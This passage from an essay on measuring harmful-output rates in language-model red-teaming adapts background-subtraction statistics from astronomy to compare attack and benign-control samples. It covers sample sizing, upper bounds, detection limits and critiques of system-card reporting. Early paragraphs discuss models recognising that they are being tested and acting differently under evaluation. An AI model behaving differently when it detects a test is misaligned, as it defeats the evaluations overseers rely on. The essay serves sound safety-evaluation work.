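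A model could easily take a red team's benign prompts for tests of ability and its adversarial prompts for tests of safety, which would put the two samples on opposite sides of this split. The split also means that $d$ can be negative, so a single recognition rate does not show even the direction of the error. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for recognition, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. A score of 6 means that internal evidence links the recognition to a concrete choice the model made. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can use the 43% to correct a harm rate.

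Building tests from real conversations makes a model less likely to recognize that it is being tested. In Williams and colleagues' replays, all three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real traffic. This works for ordinary prompts, but an attack is still recognizable even in a test built from a real conversation.

A red team can at least look for the effect by telling the model, in a random half of each sample, that it is being tested. If the harmful-output rate changes, the team has a rough value of $d$ for each sample. If the rate stays the same, being tested may not affect the model's behaviour, or the model may have detected that the other half was a test too.

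## Planning, checking and reporting the estimate

The team in the running example drew twice as many control responses as red-team responses. Making more of the 6,000 responses red-team responses would have given a more precise estimate of the excess, because most of its uncertainty comes from the red-team side.

### Dividing the responses between the two samples

Let $p_{\rm on}$ and $p_{\rm off}$ be the expected flag rates and $n_{\rm on}$ and $n_{\rm off}$ the sample sizes. When flags are rare, the variance of the excess rate is

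$$\frac{p_{\rm on}}{n_{\rm on}}+\frac{p_{\rm off}}{n_{\rm off}}.$$

Adding one response to the on sample lowers this by about $p_{\rm on}/n_{\rm on}^2$, and taking one from the control raises it by about $p_{\rm off}/n_{\rm off}^2$. At the best split the two changes are equal, so

$$\frac{n_{\rm off}}{n_{\rm on}}=\sqrt{\frac{p_{\rm off}}{p_{\rm on}}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.60}{1.35}}\approx0.67.$$

| Red-team and control responses | Standard error of the excess rate |
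|---|---|
| 2,000 and 4,000 | 0.287 points |
| 3,000 and 3,000 | 0.255 points |
| 3,600 and 2,400 | 0.250 points |

Pauw and Tardif (2012), in *The optimal division between sample and background measurement time*, derive the same rule for photon-counting experiments. They note that physicists often waste time by measuring the background for as long as the sample, or longer, because it produces so few counts. They suggest a quick preliminary scan to estimate the ratio of the two rates. A red team can do the same with a small pilot, and a rough ratio is enough, since even an equal split reduces precision by only 2% here. *Faster Background Determination* optimises the same choice for gamma-ray telescopes and finds that an equal split is best only for weak sources. When the source is strong, the observer should spend more time on it than on the background.

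Red-team responses usually cost more, because somebody has to devise the attacks. If they cost $c_{\rm on}$ each and control responses cost $c_{\rm off}$, the best ratio becomes

$$\frac{n_{\rm off}}{n_{\rm on}}=\sqrt{\frac{p_{\rm off}\,c_{\rm on}}{p_{\rm on}\,c_{\rm off}}}.$$

The running example's ratio of 2 would be right if a red-team response cost nine times as much as a control response. With several responses per prompt, each flag rate should also be multiplied by its design effect. The design effects estimated earlier, 1.94 and 1.12, lower the ratio for equal costs from 0.67 to 0.51.

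### How many responses to collect

For two samples of equal size, a one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two flag rates if each sample contains about

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,[\,p_{\rm on}(1-p_{\rm on})+p_{\rm off}(1-p_{\rm off})\,]}{(p_{\rm on}-p_{\rm off})^2}$$

responses. The 1.645 is the test's threshold in standard deviations, and the 0.842 provides the 80% chance of exceeding it. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the formula gives 3,679, the figure that Kaur reports for telling a model from one half as harmful. A two-sided test needs 4,670. Kaur also calculates that AdvBench, with its 520 requests, would detect that difference only 23% of the time.

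The next table applies the formula to a background of 0.6%. Its last column uses the two design effects.

| Excess to detect | Responses in each sample, if independent | With ten responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 points | 2,100 | 3,600 |
| 0.375 points | 6,900 | 11,200 |
| 0.1 points | 80,000 | 125,000 |

Small excesses take many responses to detect by subtraction because the number of false alarms varies by more than the harm adds. Far fewer are needed if a person reads the flagged responses and picks out the real harm. If the judge catches real harm in 0.1% of responses, 1,600 independent red-team responses have an 80% chance of containing at least one such case. The judge would flag about 11 of them, and a person could find any such case in about an hour. Detecting the same excess by subtracting the benign control's flag rate would need 160,000 responses.

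### When the count is zero

If each response has probability $p$ of being harmful, the chance that none of $n$ independent responses is harmful is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$. This falls to 5% when $np=\ln 20\approx3$. If no harmful responses are found, the 95% upper bound on $p$ is therefore about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. Kaur gives exact upper bounds of 0.57% for no harmful responses in 520 and 0.14% for none in 2,100.

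The rule needs adjusting for harmful responses that the judge misses. With a sensitivity of 0.8, no flags in 2,000 responses gives a bound of $3/(0.8\times2{,}000)$, or 0.19%, instead of 0.15%. The rule is also inaccurate for very small samples. Ten harmless responses to one prompt are compatible with a harm rate of up to 26%, where the rule would give 30%. Angell and colleagues found requests for which harmful answers appeared only after 10,000 or more samples, so ten harmless responses provide almost no evidence about rare failures.

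A bound on a model's harm rate may be only weak evidence that the model has improved. Suppose a developer wants to know whether the rate is 0.1% or half that. Kaur shows that a clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, so a 50% probability of the higher rate would fall to 43%. If the two candidate rates were 1% and 0.5%, 138 clean responses would halve the odds of the higher rate and 458 would cut them to a tenth.

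### An upper bound and a detection limit

Astronomers use "upper limit" for two different quantities, which *On Computing Upper Limits to Source Intensities* (Kashyap, van Dyk and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes. The first, an upper bound, is the top of an interval calculated from the observed counts, like every upper limit given so far. The second, called a detection limit here, is the smallest signal that the experiment would have a stated chance of detecting. It depends on the background and the test, not on the count in the on sample.

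With 24 flags in the control, the exact binomial test reaches the 5% level only if the on sample has at least 21 flags. The background accounts for about 12 of these. For an 80% chance of reaching 21, the attacks would have to add about 13 flags, or 0.65% of the responses.

| Flags in the on sample | 95% upper bound on the added flags (flat prior) | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 13 |
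| 12 | 9.5 | 13 |
| 27 | 25.5 | 13 |

If there are no false alarms and a single flag counts as a detection, $3/n$ is both the upper bound after a count of zero and the detection limit, the rate that the test has a 95% chance of detecting. Otherwise a report needs both figures. The upper bound shows how high the rate of harmful outputs may still be. Readers also need the detection limit to judge whether the test could have detected a rate high enough to worry about.

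A detection limit means little without two probabilities, the risk of a false detection and the chance of detecting a real source. Kashyap and colleagues want both published with the limit. Astronomers traditionally require only a 50% chance of detection, which would lower the limit of 13 to about 9, but they also use a much stricter test for false detections. In one of the paper's examples, the expected background is 2 counts, the risk of a false detection is at most 0.3% and the limit is 5.7 counts. The paper gives the threshold as seven counts, but a limit of 5.7 corresponds to a threshold of eight.

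They also warn against publishing an interval only when there is a detection. Only high counts pass the test, so the published intervals tend to be too high. In extreme cases, fewer than 25% of these nominal 95% intervals contain the true value. A red team should publish an interval for every harm category it tested, including those with no significant excess.

### Choosing an estimator

The simplest formula divides the excess by its standard error, and *Analysis of cosmic ray data* restricts it to counts large enough for a normal approximation. The exact binomial test that Cousins and colleagues recommend works at any count, as does Casadei's significance calculation. If the background is uncertain for reasons beyond its own count, Casadei's calculation can account for the extra uncertainty by widening the gamma distribution for the background.

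| Situation | To test for an excess | To estimate its size |
|---|---|---|
| More than about 10 flags in each sample | Exact binomial test, checked against Li and Ma's formula | Profile likelihood |
| Fewer flags than that | Exact binomial test | Bayesian posterior under two priors |
| No flags in the on sample | No test needed | Rule of three, adjusted for sensitivity |
| More than about 10% of responses flagged | Fisher's exact test | Profile likelihood with binomial probabilities |
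| Background ratio $k$ uncertain | Spengler's formula, or Casadei's at low counts | Sampling recipe with a prior on $k$ |
| Several responses per prompt | Exact test on flagged prompts | Bootstrap over prompts, or a beta-binomial model if flags are few |
| Few enough flags to read | Exact test on the confirmed flags | Exact Poisson interval for the confirmed flags |

More than one row may apply. The running example has enough flags for the first row, but it also has an uncertain $k$ and ten responses per prompt.

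### Seeding the on sample with known harm

Before relying on the estimate, the team can add responses that people have confirmed as harmful and check that the excess rises by the right amount. Suppose it adds 40 to the 2,000 red-team responses. With a sensitivity of 0.8, the judge should flag about 32 of them. The on count would then rise from 27 to 59, $\alpha$ would rise to 0.51, and the excess would rise from 15 to 46.8. Dividing the increase of 31.8 by $\eta-f=0.794$ gives about 40, the number added.

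Chance would produce about 27 to 37 flags among the seeds. If the judge flagged only 20, the sensitivity would be closer to 0.5, and the estimated harmful-output rate would be 1.5% instead of 0.94%.

The team should add the seeds to the data before any step that could lose them. A script that cuts off long responses, removes duplicates or drops anything it can't parse may discard harmful outputs before the judge runs, and a separate measurement of the judge's sensitivity would not include that loss. The seeds should also match the tested model's own responses in length and format. The team removes the seeds before calculating the final result.

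Seeding tests the judge and the counting, but not the attacks. To test the attacks, Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the whole red-team procedure on a reference model known to be capable of the harm. If the attacks rarely succeed even on that model, their failure against the tested model shows little. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the attacks' success rate on them. That rate may overstate how well the attacks work on the tested model if the tested model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

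### Simulating a test with no added harm

The second check asks how often the analysis reports an excess when there isn't one:

1. Give each of the 200 red-team and 400 control prompts a false-alarm probability, drawn from beta distributions with an average of 0.6% and the estimated correlations.
2. Draw ten simulated responses to each prompt.
3. Run the real analysis code on the results, including any exclusions, early stopping or choice of the best attack.
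4. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often the test reports an excess at the 5% level.

If the code treats the responses as independent but the prompts have design effects of 1.94 and 1.12, a normal approximation gives a false-rejection rate of about 10%, twice the nominal level. If the code also assumes a background ratio of 1 when the true ratio is 1.3, the rate rises to about 27%. With 10,000 runs, the simulation measures a 5% rate to within about 0.4 percentage points, easily enough to reveal errors of this size.

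The same program can calculate the detection limit if simulated harm is added in increasing amounts. Kashyap and colleagues recommend this kind of simulation when a detection procedure is too complicated for a formula. The simulation can expose a fault in the analysis, but it cannot test whether the chosen value of $k$ is right, because $k$ is an input. The mock red-team exercise described earlier provides evidence about that.

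### The running example with every correction

Suppose the team has estimated false-alarm rates for refusals, redirections and garbled text separately, and concludes that $k$ is 1.25 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The judge caught 40 of 50 known harmful responses, so its sensitivity is about 0.8. The flags are spread over the prompts as in the earlier table, and all 24 control flags are false alarms. The corrected estimate is

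$$\hat\theta=\frac{N_{\rm on}-k\alpha N_{\rm off}}{n_{\rm on}(\eta-kf)}=\frac{27-15}{2{,}000\times(0.8-0.0075)}=0.76\%.$$

Its variance has five parts. In squared flags, before the division by sensitivity, they are:

- 27.0 from the on count;
- 9.4 from the control count, which $k$ now multiplies;
- 25.4 from the clustering in both samples;
- 9.0 from the uncertainty in $k$, since an error of 0.25 shifts the background by 3 flags;
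- 0.7 from the uncertainty in the sensitivity.

The total is 71.5, so the standard error is 8.5 flags, compared with 5.7 for plain subtraction. The table shows each correction alone and then all of them together. Every interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

| Corrections | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75% | 0.19% to 1.31% |
| Sensitivity only | 0.94% | 0.22% to 1.67% |
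| Clustering only | 0.75% | 0.00% to 1.50% |
| Background ratio only | 0.60% | −0.06% to 1.26% |
| All three | 0.76% | −0.29% to 1.80% |

The estimate has hardly changed, because the higher background removes a fifth of the excess and the correction for missed harm adds it back. But the interval is nearly twice as wide and now includes zero. A rate can't be negative, so the team would report an interval of 0% to 1.8%, and could no longer claim that the attacks added harm.

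Clustering widens the interval most, accounting for over a third of the variance. With ten times as many prompts, the largest contributor would be uncertainty in $k$, at more than half.

### What to report

Kaur's template for reporting red-team tests that find nothing includes the harm category, the kind of attack, the unit of analysis, exact counts in that unit, the number of responses per prompt, their correlation, and the smallest effect the test was designed to detect. A report of an on/off estimate also needs the control's flag count, a description of the judge, the judge's sensitivity, and the evidence for $k$.

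The election test in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 is a suitable example. It has 300 prompts that violate Anthropic's usage policy and 300 benign ones. Without a system prompt, the model gave harmless responses to 99.67% (± 0.66%) of the violating prompts and refused none of the benign ones.

| A report should state | In the card's election results |
|---|---|
| The harm, and whether the estimate covers all of it or only what attacks add | Violations of Anthropic's usage policy; all harm |
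| Where the prompts came from and whether they were fixed in advance | An existing benchmark based on patterns in real use |
| The model's settings | With and without the default system prompt |
| Prompts in each sample | 300 and 300 |
| Responses per prompt | Not given |
| Flags in the on sample, as a whole number | Not given, but 0.33% suggests one prompt |
| Harm flags in the control | Not given; the card has a refusal rate instead |
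| The judge and its instructions | Not given with the results |
| Sensitivity and background ratio, with evidence | Not given |
| Flags per prompt, or their correlation | Not given |
| Intervals and the method behind them | Margins without a method, and none for scores of 100% |
| Detection limit | Not given |

For Claude Opus 5, the same table gives a refusal rate of 0.17% on the benign prompts, or one in 600, so at least some prompts must have had more than one response. If one violating prompt in 300 produced harm, the exact 95% interval for the harmful share runs from 0.01% to 1.84%. The card's margin gives an upper limit of only 0.99% and a lower limit below zero. By the rule of three, a perfect score on 300 prompts is still compatible with a harm rate of about 1%, so the scores of 99.67% and 100% don't show that either model is safer.

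The excess cannot be calculated from a refusal rate. Anthropic's later card for Claude Opus 5.5 also summarises its standard tests by harmless responses and over-refusals. For the election test, running the harm judge on the benign responses would add little, because a false-alarm rate of 0.6% would produce only about two flags in 300 responses. Reading the response behind the 0.33% would be quicker.

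A benign control would be more useful for the card's test on disordered eating, where 4.31% of Mythos 5.1's responses to risky requests were not harmless, compared with 2.12% for Mythos 5. The card describes the two models as comparable, but the difference of 2.2 points is nearly twice the margin of about 1.2 points obtained by combining the two published margins. The new model may be more harmful on this subject, or the judge may wrongly flag more of its harmless answers because of their wording. Counting the harm flags on each model's responses to benign requests, and having people read some of the flagged responses from both models, would help distinguish between the two explanations.
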